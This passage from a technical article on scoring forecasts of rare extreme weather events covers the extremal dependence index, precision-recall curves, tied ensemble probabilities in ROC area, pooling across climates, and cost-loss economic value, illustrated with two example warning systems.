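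Ferro and Stephenson repaired both problems by replacing the base rate with the false alarm rate, F. Their extremal dependence index is

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

The extremal dependence index (EDI) ranges from −1 to 1, and random forecasts score 0 in large samples. It rises with the hit rate H and falls with the false alarm rate F. When there are as many warnings as events, F is close to the base rate p for rare events, so the index keeps the useful limit of the earlier score. A symmetric version, SEDI, adds matching terms in 1 − F and 1 − H so that swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" doesn't change the score.

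EDI is closely related to AUC. Ferro and Stephenson show that all points with EDI equal to k lie on the ROC curve H = F^((1−k)/(1+k)). The area under that curve is (1 + k)/2, so its ROC skill score is k. EDI is therefore the ROC skill score a system would have if its full curve had this shape and passed through its one observed point.

The next table gives the scores of the two example systems, with their hit rates and false alarm rates held fixed.

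| Score | A at 1% | B at 1% | A at 10% | B at 10% | A at 30% | B at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce score | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| EDI | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| SEDI | 0.842 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.845 |
| Critical success index | 0.375 | 0.043 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

B is ahead on the Peirce score and EDI, and the two systems are almost level on SEDI. On the critical success index, A is far ahead when events are rare, and B is slightly ahead once the base rate passes about 28%. A leads when events are rare because the index counts a miss as heavily as a false alarm, and at a base rate of 1%, A makes 100 errors while B makes 1,990. Whether the two errors should count equally depends on how much harm each one does, which the index doesn't measure.

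Ferro and Stephenson recommend calculating EDI only after recalibrating the forecasts so that there are as many warnings as events, and doing so reverses B's lead. A has 120 flags for 100 extreme days, while B has 2,070. Neither system ranks its flagged days, so the only way to get 100 warnings from each is to choose flags at random. On average, A would then catch 50 extreme days and B would catch four or five, giving an EDI of 0.77 for A and 0.19 for B.

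The reversal doesn't prove that A is better. A real version of System B would probably have an underlying temperature or probability that could identify its most dangerous days, and recalibration would then lower its score much less. Some warning services also deliberately issue more warnings than there are events. Stephenson and colleagues mention tornado warnings, which people judge at face value. Recalibrating such a system to issue fewer warnings tests how well it finds the most dangerous cases, but doesn't test the warnings the public receives.

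### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve takes the base rate into account without requiring a choice of decision threshold. It plots precision against the hit rate, also called recall, as the threshold varies. Each point can be calculated from the base rate and a point on the ROC curve, because precision depends only on the base rate, the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

A forecast without skill has a precision equal to the base rate at every hit rate. For a base rate of 1%, its precision-recall curve is a horizontal line at 0.01, and the area under the curve is also 0.01.

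Davis and Goadrich proved in 2006 that one forecast dominates another on the ROC curve exactly when it dominates on the precision-recall curve. Pic and colleagues restate the theorem for forecasts whose ROC curves have been made concave. The theorem holds because, at a given base rate and hit rate, a lower false alarm rate always means higher precision. A forecast with fewer false alarms at every hit rate therefore has higher precision at every hit rate, and vice versa. If the ROC curves cross, neither forecast dominates on the precision-recall curve either.

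The ROC and precision-recall curves can look very different, though. B's 1,980 false alarms move it only a fifth of the way across the horizontal axis of the ROC plot, but they put it near the bottom of the precision-recall plot. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.31 for A and 0.04 for B, which reverses the order given by AUC.

Joining the points with straight lines works for AUC but gives the wrong value for this area. Suppose a user acts on all of A's flags and on a random half of the other days. The hit rate is 0.80 and the precision is 0.016 (80 hits among 5,060 warnings). A straight line between A's point and the point for acting every day would give a precision of 0.255 at the same hit rate. Using such lines throughout would raise A's area from 0.31 to 0.40, although no user could obtain the extra precision.

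Pooling places is also more hazardous. Pic and colleagues proved that adding up the counts of yes-or-no forecasts across locations preserves dominance in hit rate and false alarm rate, but can destroy it in hit rate and precision. An invented case with 100 events in each of two cities shows how:

| | Forecast X | Forecast Y |
|---|---|---|
| City 1, hits / warnings | 90 / 100 | 89 / 100 |
| City 2, hits / warnings | 50 / 500 | 5 / 55 |
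| Both cities, hits / warnings | 140 / 600 | 94 / 155 |
| Precision in both cities together | 0.23 | 0.61 |

X has a higher hit rate and higher precision than Y in each city, but much lower precision overall, because most of X's warnings are in the city where warnings are less precise. Pic and colleagues show that this reversal can't happen if the two forecasts issue the same number of warnings at each location.

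### Is the area better for rare events?

Machine-learning researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve over AUC when events are rare. The usual reason, given in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by a very large number of non-events, so it can be low even when there are many false alarms. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying rare cases, cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier and adds that a large improvement in finding rare cases may barely change AUC.

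McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the general recommendation is wrong. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that researchers often made the claim without a citation or credited it to papers that didn't argue for it. Their main argument is mathematical. For each event, take its forecast value t as the decision threshold. Let F(t) be the false alarm rate at that threshold and W(t) the share of all cases with a higher forecast. Then, averaging over the events,

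AUC = 1 − average of F(t),

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of F(t)/W(t).

Of the differences, only the division by W(t) depends on the forecast. W(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes false alarms there count for much more than those further down.

Correcting an error near the top of a ranking can raise the precision-recall area far more than correcting one lower down. In a ranking of 10,000 days with 100 events and no ties, if the first day is a non-event and the second is an event, swapping them raises the area by 0.005, using the common estimate that averages the precision at each event. If the 80th event is in 1,001st place, just below a non-event, swapping those two raises the area by less than a millionth. AUC rises by about a millionth in both cases, because each swap corrects one pair.

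McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and the precision-recall area should depend on how the forecast will be used, not on how rare the event is. If false alarms are expensive, or a city can open its cooling centres on only a few days a year, mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most and the precision-recall area is more suitable. If misses are far worse than false alarms, mistakes lower down matter more, because the missed events are there. When models are compared without a known use, they favour AUC because it weights mistakes equally wherever they occur in the ranking.

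This counters the claim that the precision-recall area is better *because* events are rare, but treating mistakes equally isn't neutral. Pic and colleagues say that ROC curves can be ranked objectively only when one dominates the other, and that any single number used to rank crossing curves assumes a particular kind of user. The usual complaint about AUC is also partly right. B's false alarm rate of 0.20 conceals 1,980 false alarms, and a user who can't tolerate them needs a measure that shows them. Precision at a usable decision threshold does this more directly than either AUC or the precision-recall area.

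McDermott and colleagues also object that the precision-recall area favors improvements in groups with higher base rates. They proved that if the forecasts are calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, and that rate is low enough, the single correction that most improves the precision-recall area will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation, they gave two groups base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Choosing by overall AUC improved discrimination in both groups, while choosing by the precision-recall area improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. Tests on four real data sets supported the prediction where the base rates differed most, but gave mixed results where they were closer.

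In weather forecasting, the groups could be cities. If the threshold is fixed at 35°C, tuning a model on the area under the precision-recall curve for all cities pooled could mainly improve forecasts for cities where such heat is common, even though people in cooler cities may be less prepared for it. Using a local percentile as each city's threshold would largely remove this bias by making the base rates equal.

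### A measure with a fixed trade-off

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, tries to keep a tunable trade-off while leaving out the base rate. The main "rare-event-stable" measure is

M = H / (αF + 1 − α),

where α is between 0 and 1 and expresses how much the user minds false alarms compared with misses. The decision threshold that maximises M depends on α and the ROC curve but not on the base rate. Nikolopoulos contrasts this with measures such as the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, and whose best threshold moves towards an extreme as events get rarer.

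The new measure, M, is closely related to the critical success index, which is pH / (p + (1 − p)F). Replacing the real base rate p with 1 − α and dividing by 1 − α gives M. M therefore ranks forecasts as the critical success index would if the base rate were 1 − α, whatever the real one is. With α at 0.5, it ranks them as if half of all days were extreme.

For the two example systems, M is higher for B when α is below about 0.72 and higher for A when α is above it. The critical success index makes the same switch at a base rate of 28%. Nikolopoulos suggests setting α to the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. With that rule, M would rank A first only if a false alarm cost more than about 2.6 times as much as a miss. Yet at a base rate of 1%, B adds 64 false alarms for each miss it avoids. If the two errors cost the same, A is therefore cheaper,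 but M still ranks B first.

Nikolopoulos acknowledges that M matches a user's costs only if the cost of a miss is proportional to 1/p, so that missing an event ten times rarer does ten times the harm. That may be roughly true for some hazards, since people prepare less for what they seldom see. But it is a strong assumption, and it cannot be confirmed from the forecasts.

The simulations also give only weak support to the criticism of AUC. Nikolopoulos reports that AUC approaches 1 and stops separating models as events get rarer. But the simulations draw the scores of events and non-events from two fixed distributions, so the true AUC can't change with the base rate. For the "moderate" pair, it is 0.976 throughout. Any drift must come from sampling or from the calculation. According to the appendix, Nikolopoulos also left AUC out for samples of a million cases or more, which excludes the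 rarest events.

A test on consumer-credit records raises the more basic question of whether a stable threshold is desirable. In the test data, 6.64% of borrowers defaulted, and Nikolopoulos removed defaulters until the base rate was as low as 0.1%. The best threshold for the F1 score ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, while the average best threshold for M stayed between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on α. Relative to their size, M's thresholds varied at least as much as F1's.

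The rise in the F1 threshold was also in the right direction. Removing defaulters left the model's predicted probabilities unchanged, so they became far too high. If they were calibrated before, a predicted risk of 5% would correspond to a true risk of about 0.07% at the lowest base rate. A lender who wanted to act at a true risk of 5% would have to raise the threshold on the predicted probability from 5% to about 79%.

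## How rarity distorts the AUC that is computed

If a forecasting system's hit rates and false alarm rates stay the same as events get rarer, its true AUC does too. But the AUC calculated from an ensemble can still fall. An ensemble has a limited number of members, so when the event is rare, most days get a forecast probability of zero. When a day with the event and a day without it get the same forecast, the pair counts as only half a correct ranking.

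### The missing part of the curve

When the forecast probability is the share of members above the event threshold, an ensemble of M members can only give 0, 1/M, 2/M and so on up to 1. The lowest non-zero forecast from 50 members is 2%. Many systems that forecast several weeks ahead run only a few members. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (Fahad and Singh, 2026) uses an archive of four-member forecasts, whose probabilities can only change in steps of 25%.

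These steps are too coarse for rare events. With 50 members, a day with a true risk of 0.5% and a day with a true risk of 0.01% will usually both get a forecast of zero, although the event is 50 times as likely on the first day.

The most lenient rule on the ROC plot, apart from acting every day, is to act when at least one ensemble member exceeds the threshold. When the event is rare, few days without it meet even this condition, so the points crowd into the lower left corner. A straight line joins the last of them to the top right corner. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson (2021), in *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events*, call the area under the straight lines between points the trapezoidal AUC, which is the ordinary AUC.

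They give a rule of thumb for how much of the curve is missing: for a nearly calibrated ensemble, it is half when the base rate is 1/M. The rule follows from the slope of the curve. Among days with a forecast probability of q, the odds of the event are q/(1 − q). Dividing by the overall odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, gives the slope at that point:

slope = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − p) / p].

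The curve's slope is 1 where q equals p, which is the midpoint if the curve is symmetric. The lowest non-zero forecast from M members is 1/M, so if the base rate is also 1/M, the points stop about halfway along the curve. With 50 members, this happens at a base rate of 2%, and at 1% more than half of the curve is missing.

An invented forecast shows how large this distortion can be. Its values follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, one for events and one for non-events, and their means are two standard deviations apart. The true AUC is therefore 0.921 at every base rate. The forecast probabilities are calibrated, except that every probability below 2% becomes zero, roughly as in a 50-member ensemble.

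| Base rate | Hit rate at the last point | False alarm rate at the last point | Trapezoidal AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.917 |
| 2% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.881 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.845 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.006 | 0.650 |

The system ranks the days equally well in every row, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that it had lost most of its skill. The same effect may explain part of the fall in the ECMWF ensemble's ROC skill score that Zhao and colleagues found for rarer warm extremes.

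### Fitting a smooth curve

One way to fill in the missing part is to assume a shape for the whole curve. The binormal model assumes that the forecasts follow one normal distribution before events and another before non-events. The curve and its area are then

H = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(F)) and AUC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The constant a is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread before events, and b is the spread before non-events divided by the spread before events. To estimate a and b, an analyst applies Φ⁻¹ to each hit rate and false alarm rate and draws a straight line through the results. In the invented example, every point lies on the line with a = 2 and b = 1, so the fit recovers the true AUC of 0.921 even from points in the corner.

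Real forecasts may not follow the binormal model. Gneiting and Vogel point out that a binormal curve is concave only if b is 1. With any other value, a higher forecast sometimes goes with a lower risk. They propose a more flexible family of curves based on the beta distribution, which fitted their examples better, especially when they required the curves to be concave. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson used the binormal model without testing its assumption, though they report that it fitted their data well.

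The trapezoidal AUC measures how well the forecasts, as issued, separate events from non-events, while the fitted AUC estimates how well the system could separate them if its forecasts had enough steps.

### What raises the two areas

Ben Bouallègue and Richardson compared the two areas on ECMWF's 50-member forecasts of daily rainfall, checked against weather stations around the world from September 2019 to August 2020. The event was more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours, with a base rate of about 1%.

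| Change to the forecasts | Trapezoidal AUC | Fitted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One day ahead instead of five | +4.8% | +4.2% |
| Random spread added to each member | +4.5% | almost none |
| Random spread added, with two draws per member | +7.9% | almost none |
| 50 original members instead of 10 | +7.4% | +1.5% |

Both areas under the curve reflected the real improvement from forecasting one day ahead instead of five. The random spread represented the difference between average rainfall over a grid box and rainfall at a single station. Its distribution depended only on the rainfall each member already predicted, so it added no information about which days would be wet. But it made members exceed 50 mm more often, which broke some ties at zero. Adding the spread raised the trapezoidal AUC almost as much as shortening the lead time by four days did.

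Drawing twice from the same distribution produced 100 members and raised the gain to 7.9%. The draws again added no information about the weather, so the higher trapezoidal AUC is not evidence of a better weather model. The extra spread did improve calibration and help users who would act at a risk of 2% or less.

To compare 10 and 50 original members, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson expanded both sets to 50 by adding random draws, so both had the same number of possible forecasts. The set with 50 original members contains more information, and both areas rose, but the trapezoidal one rose about five times as much. Theory predicts a 7.3% improvement in the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. The trapezoidal figure of 7.4% is close to this, but the match doesn't show that it is the right one, because the continuous ranked probability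 score also includes calibration and has a different scale.

Using the wrong event threshold can also raise the trapezoidal AUC. Ranking days by the probability of exceeding 20 mm gave a higher trapezoidal AUC for the 50 mm event than ranking them by the probability of exceeding 50 mm, but a slightly lower fitted AUC. On many days some ensemble members reached 20 mm but none reached 50 mm, so the 20 mm probability separated days that were tied on the 50 mm probability.

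In another test, the event was rain above the local 99th percentile, and they ranked days by the ensemble mean alone. The ensemble mean had a higher trapezoidal AUC than the raw probabilities, but it looked no better anywhere on a plot of precision against hit rate, and they found no user who would benefit from it. However, a larger area requires a higher curve somewhere, so if the other curve is concave, someone who acts at a very small risk must gain a little. Over most of the range, the ensemble mean did worse despite its higher AUC.

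They also calculated AUC for three rainfall thresholds in four regions and four seasons, which gave a wide range of base rates. The trapezoidal AUC dropped once the base rate fell below about 3%, close to where the rule of thumb predicts trouble for 50 members. The fitted AUC rose slightly as events became rarer. The drop came from having too few members, but a centre that saw only the trapezoidal figures might conclude that its model fails on the heaviest rain.

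### Breaking the ties

Ben Bouallègue and Richardson's remedy is to rank the days on which no member exceeds the threshold by their ensemble mean, using 13 levels from 0.1 to 15 mm. If the mean exceeds k of the levels, the day gets a value of k/700 instead of zero. For example, an ensemble mean of 9 mm exceeds 11 levels and gives 11/700, or about 1.6%. The highest possible value, 13/700, is still below the 2% for a day with one member above the threshold. These values set the order of the days and aren't calibrated probabilities.

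With this change, the trapezoidal AUC came very close to the fitted AUC of the original forecasts. That supports the fitted curve in this case, and it shows that users could already get the potential skill by looking at the ensemble mean as well as the count. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson recommend calculating both areas. If they are similar, the forecasts have enough steps. If the trapezoidal area is clearly lower, using the ensemble better could help.

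In *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026) used a similar method for heat records, which they defined as temperatures above the local maximum for that month in 1979–2017. They added to each probability a number that increased with the ensemble mean but was never larger than a millionth. This breaks ties without changing the order of days that had different probabilities.

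Breaking ties by temperature greatly raises the AUC of Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model from Huawei. The model gives a single temperature forecast, so its raw probability of a record is always 0 or 1. Over the first seven days, it forecast records only 67% as often as they occurred, so its hit rate can't have been much above 0.67. Its AUC could therefore have been at most about 0.84 from yes-or-no forecasts alone. Wang and colleagues broke ties by temperature and report an AUC of 0.978, almost the same as the 0.980 of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble.

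The higher figure is fair if users can see the forecast temperature and choose their own decision threshold. But the example shows how misleading it is to compare a model scored on yes-or-no forecasts with an ensemble scored on 51 possible probabilities. Zhao and colleagues compared single forecasts with an ensemble in this way, so part of the ensemble's large lead on the ROC skill score came from having more thresholds.

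Scores based on simple counts are still used for rare events. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) calculates the ROC skill score at the 99th percentile from the number of members above the threshold, and converts the counts into probabilities with a standard statistical formula. No such formula can break ties, because days with the same count get the same probability.

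A larger ensemble also has an advantage on the trapezoidal AUC, because it can produce more distinct forecast values and so usually has fewer ties. Wang and colleagues applied a correction for ensemble size to the continuous ranked probability score.

Another solution is to compare ensembles of equal size. Fahad and Singh used machine learning to generate 90-member forecasts from their four-member archive. For rainfall, the 90 members improved the uncorrected continuous ranked probability score by 32.2% over the original four. When Fahad and Singh scored only four generated members at a time, the improvement was 22.0%, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

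### How many events are enough

Breaking ties doesn't create more events to learn from. *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* gives a formula for the variance of an estimated AUC. When non-events greatly outnumber events, it reduces to roughly

variance ≈ (Q − AUC²) / n,

where n is the number of events and Q is the chance that a random event has a higher forecast than both of two random non-events. The number of non-events drops out, so adding more ordinary days barely improves the estimate.

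For the invented forecast with a true AUC of 0.921, Q is 0.866. If the days are independent and the forecasts have no ties, the 95% margin of error for the AUC is about ±0.08 with 10 events, ±0.025 with 100 and ±0.008 with 1,000. So a difference of 0.02 in AUC between two models would be hard to establish from 100 events, although scoring both on the same days usually makes the comparison more precise.

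A medical simulation supports the view that the number of events matters more than the base rate. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) used health records in which 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt, and varied the size of the data sets. Bias and instability in AUC depended on the number of events, and the bias was close to zero when there were 1,000 events. This counters the objection that rarity itself makes AUC unreliable, but a larger sample would not remove the ties in a 50-member ensemble.

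Ben Bouallègue and Richardson also found that sampling error grew as rain became rarer. The fitted AUC was the most uncertain, because it is hard to estimate the slope of a line from points crowded into a corner. They considered both the trapezoidal and fitted AUCs too uncertain for useful conclusions when the base rate was below about 1%. Splitting the zero forecasts by the ensemble mean gave steadier results.

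At a base rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 events at one place would take about 274 years of daily forecasts. Researchers therefore combine many places, but neighbouring places share the same heatwaves, so 1,000 events on a map may represent only a few independent ones. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole weeks of forecasts, keeping each day's map intact.

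### Mixing hot and cool places

Pooling forecasts from places with different climates can raise AUC without any skill at forecasting the weather. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where every forecast is a random draw from the local climate. The event is a temperature above zero on an arbitrary scale. When the islands have the same climate, the pooled forecasts have no skill. As one island gets warmer and the other colder, the pooled ROC skill score rises towards 1.

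An example with two cities, each with 1,000 days of data, shows where the false skill comes from. The hot city exceeds 35°C on 100 days and the cool city on 10. The forecast is always 10% in the hot city and 1% in the cool one, so its AUC within each city is 0.5.

| Event day | Non-event day | Number of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot city | Cool city | 99,000 | correct |
| Cool city | Hot city | 9,000 | wrong |
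| Either city | Same city | 99,900 | tied |

The pooled AUC is (99,000 + 49,950) / 207,900 = 0.716. All of the apparent skill comes from knowing which city is hotter.

This false skill can reverse a ranking. Suppose another system forecasts the departure from the local normal and has an AUC of 0.70 in each city. If its forecasts before events have the same distribution in both cities, and so do its forecasts before non-events, its pooled AUC is also 0.70. It would rank below the constant forecasts, although only it helps anyone decide which days to prepare for.

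Pooling also shrinks the differences in AUC between good forecasts. If every forecast in the hot city is higher than every forecast in the cool one, raising the AUC within each city from 0.70 to 0.90 raises the pooled AUC only from 0.81 to 0.91. Hamill and Juras warn that two models may look equally good because both get credit for differences in climate.

Places where the event is common can also dominate the pooled score. In another of their examples, forecasts are useless on one island and good on the other. They used the equitable threat score, which is the critical success index corrected for hits expected by chance. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the pooled score was 0.19, roughly midway between the two islands' scores. When the base rate on the well-forecast island rose to 26%, the pooled score rose to 0.50, because that island then accounted for more than 98%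 of the hits.

The effect was large in real forecasts too. For winter rainfall above 5 mm in the United States, the pooled equitable threat score was about 0.415. When Hamill and Juras grouped places by how often such rain fell and scored each group separately, the average was about 0.28.

Hamill and Juras recommend this kind of separate scoring where there are enough cases, or defining the event by a local percentile. In the two-city example, scoring the cities separately gives the constant forecasts an AUC of 0.5, as it should. Local percentiles may change the question, though, since a health service may need to know about days above 35°C. Hamill and Juras also suggest checking that a climatological forecast gets a score of zero before trusting the score of any other forecast.

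The weight given to each place matters even without differences in climate. Wang and colleagues weighted grid cells by area for their other main scores but gave every case equal weight in AUC. On their grid, a cell at 60°N covers half the area of one at the equator, so northern land counts for more in their AUC than its area justifies.

### When combined curves cross

Even when every place has the same base rate, combining their ROC curves can be a problem. To add up the counts, an analyst must decide which points on the different places' curves to match. If the points are matched poorly, the combined curves of two forecasts can cross even when one forecast dominates the other at every place.

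Pic and colleagues found this with three models at two grid points, near Shetland and in eastern Greenland. For temperatures above the local 75th percentile two days ahead, the curve for ECMWF's high-resolution forecast dominated GraphCast's, which dominated Pangu-Weather's, at both points. They then combined each model's curves from the two points using two published methods. One, from GraphCast's developers, stretches each forecast's departure from the local median by a common factor. The other shifts each forecast by a common multiple of the local standard deviation. With both methods, the combined curves for ECMWF and GraphCast crossed.

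A simplified example, adapted from one of theirs, shows how this happens. Temperatures and forecasts in two cities follow normal distributions around the local average, and the event is a day above the local 95th percentile. In each city, the correlation with temperature is 0.85 for Forecast X and 0.80 for Forecast Y, so X dominates Y in both. X varies as much as the temperature in City 1 but twice as much in City 2, while Y varies equally in both.

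If the decision threshold equals the event threshold, X flags 5% of days in City 1 and 21% in City 2. Over both cities, it catches about 75% of events with a false alarm rate of 0.095. Y can catch about 78% at the same false alarm rate with a single, lower threshold for both cities. X does worse because its rule is strict in City 1 and lenient in City 2, where the additional false alarms come with relatively few additional hits. At much lower decision thresholds, X does better again.

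To prevent such crossings, Pic and colleagues propose matching points with the same ratio of warnings to events at each place. In the example, X would then use a higher decision threshold in City 2. An alternative is to match the points where each curve meets the same downward-sloping line on the ROC plot. They prove that both methods preserve dominance if the algorithm that removes dents from the curve is first applied to the forecasts at each place.

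The choice of method also affected results for extreme heat over land worldwide. With the published methods, Pangu-Weather's precision-recall curves for summer temperatures above the local 98th percentile were well below those of the other two models, and at longer lead times some of the curves crossed. With the new methods, curves for different lead times no longer crossed, and Pangu-Weather's were still generally the lowest. No model dominated at every grid point, so a higher global curve doesn't mean a model is better everywhere.

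When events are rare, the new methods have very few to work with at each grid point. The test covered one summer with two forecasts a day, or about 184 cases per grid point at each lead time. At a base rate of 2%, that is about four events, so removing the dents could noticeably improve the curve at each point by luck, before the combination begins.

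## Putting a price on misses and false alarms

Whether System A or System B is worth acting on depends on what a missed event costs compared with a false alarm. AUC does not include these costs, even when it is calculated from thousands of events with no ties and no mixing of climates. Meteorologists usually account for them with the cost-loss model, which reduces the use of a forecast to one repeated decision about whether to pay for protection today or take the risk.

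### The cost-loss model

Protecting against an event costs C whether or not the event happens, and an event without protection costs L. Anders Ångström, a Swedish meteorologist, analysed warnings this way in 1922. Thompson and Brier developed the idea in the 1950s, and from the 1960s on Allan Murphy connected it to the scoring of probability forecasts.

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
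| User protects | C | C |
| User doesn't protect | L | 0 |

If the probability of the event is q, protecting costs C for certain, and not protecting costs qL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when q is greater than the cost-loss ratio, r = C/L. If the forecast probabilities are calibrated, r is also the user's best decision threshold. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of protection that costs a tenth of the loss. That user should act when the forecast probability exceeds 10%, which means when at least six runs of a 51-run ensemble predict the event.

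The few published cost-loss ratios are low. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The studies behind these figures date from 1962 to 2001, and none concerns heat. Still, the low ratios suggest that many users should act even when the probability of an event seems small.

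### The best point on the ROC curve

With p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the average daily expense as a share of the loss is

expense / L = r[pH + (1 − p)F] + p(1 − H).

Suppose the user lowers the decision threshold slightly, so that H and F rise by small amounts dH and dF. Each extra hit replaces a loss with the cost of protection, which saves (1 − r)p dH in total. The extra false alarms cost r(1 − p) dF. Lowering the threshold pays until the two amounts are equal, at the point where the slope of the ROC curve is

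dH/dF = [(1 − p)/p] × [r/(1 − r)].

This is the slope formula from the discussion of ensembles with the forecast probability set to r, so it leads to the same decisions as the rule above.

For a base rate of 1% and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the slope is 99 × 1/9 = 11. Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it raises the hit rate by at least 11 points. ROC curves are that steep only near their left edge. For the invented forecast with two normal distributions and an AUC of 0.921, the best point has a false alarm rate of 0.014 and a hit rate of 0.42. Less than 0.006 of the area lies to the left of that point, and the rest comes from false alarm rates that are too high for this user.

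A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 would want the point on the same curve where the slope is 1, which has a false alarm rate of 0.16 and a hit rate of 0.84. If the event became ten times rarer, the user with a ratio of 0.1 would need the point where the slope is 111, which is even closer to the left edge.

System A's curve leaves the bottom left corner with a slope of 99, and System B's with a slope of 4.5. A user who needs a slope of at least 11 would therefore do better to act on A's flags and ignore B's.

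### Regret and relative economic value

Even a perfect forecast leaves the user with a bill, because protection before each event still costs C. Regret is the expected expense beyond that of a perfect forecast, divided by the loss:

regret = r(1 − p)F + (1 − r)p(1 − H).

Compared with a perfect forecast, a false alarm costs the user an extra r, spent on unneeded protection, and a miss costs an extra 1 − r, because the user loses 1 but saves the r that protection would have cost.

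Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use regret to work out what costs common scores imply. Accuracy, the share of correct forecasts, equals one minus twice the regret at r = 0.5, so ranking forecasts by accuracy means assuming that protection costs half as much as the loss. That ratio is four times the highest in Richardson's list. Yet when Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

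Regret is hard to interpret alone, because it is always small when events are rare. Relative economic value compares it with the regret of a user who knows only the base rate. Such a user can never act, which gives a regret of (1 − r)p, or always act, which gives r(1 − p). Never acting is cheaper if r is greater than p, and always acting is cheaper if r is less than p. Then

value = 1 − (regret with the forecast) / (regret of the cheaper fixed choice).

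A forecast's value is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is no better than climatology, and negative if a user would do better to ignore it. ECMWF published this approach in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), and Richardson published a journal article of the same title in 2000.

Writing out the two cases shows where value peaks:

- if r ≥ p, value = H − F × [(1 − p)/p] × [r/(1 − r)]
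- if r ≤ p, value = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − r)/r]

When r = p, the factors that multiply F and 1 − H both equal 1, so the value is H − F, the Peirce score. The value declines as r rises above p, because false alarms weigh more heavily, and as r drops below p, because misses do.

The peak comes at r = p because climatology is least useful there. Always acting and never acting cost the same, so the base rate gives no reason to prefer either. A user with a much higher ratio already knows that doing nothing is usually right, which leaves the forecast less room to improve on that choice.

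### What the two systems are worth

The next table prices 10,000 days with 100 extreme days, when protection costs 1 and the loss varies.

| | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-loss ratio | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Never act | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Act every day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Perfect forecast | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| System A | 520 | 4,120 | 40,120 |
| System B | 2,170 | 3,070 | 12,070 |
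| Value of A | 0.53 | 0.59 | −3.04 |
| Value of B | −1.30 | 0.70 | −0.21 |

With a loss of 10, B costs more than twice as much as having no forecast, although its AUC is 0.85. With a loss of 100, B is the better system. With a loss of 1,000, protecting every day costs less than following either system.

Switching from A to B adds 1,950 days of protection and prevents 30 more losses. B is therefore cheaper than A only if a loss costs more than 65 times as much as a day of protection, which means r must be below 1/65, or about 0.015. Nearly all the ratios in Richardson's list are higher than that, though the events in those studies had their own base rates.

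If the base rate rises to 10% and both systems keep their hit rates and false alarm rates, the crossing moves from 0.015 to 0.147. A user with a ratio of 0.1 should then switch from A to B, even though the user's costs and both systems' AUCs are unchanged. Over 10,000 days with a loss of 10, A would cost about 4,650 and B 3,700.

A yes-or-no forecast is useful only to users whose ratio r falls within a limited range. It beats never acting only if r is below its precision, which is the risk on a flagged day, and it beats always acting only if r is above the risk on an unflagged day. System A therefore has positive value for r between 0.004 and 0.5, and System B for r between 0.0013 and 0.043. The width of this range is the Clayton skill score, which Richardson mentions as another link between a traditional score and economic value.

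### Single forecasts and ensembles

An ensemble can serve more users than a single forecast can, because each user can choose a different probability threshold. Richardson compared ECMWF's ensemble with its single control run for rainfall above 1 mm, five days ahead. Users of the control run with cost-loss ratios near 0.3 got about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The ensemble helped a much wider range of users and gave all of them more value than the control run did. If all users had acted at the same probability, they would have lost much of this advantage.

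More recent comparisons show the same pattern, with exceptions. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that, for warm extremes above the local 90th percentile one day ahead, a single AI forecast had value at ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble from 0.01 to 0.71. Both value curves peaked at the base rate. But for strong winds, the single forecast had value at ratios up to 0.28 and the ensemble only up to 0.25, so a few users would have been better off with the single forecast.

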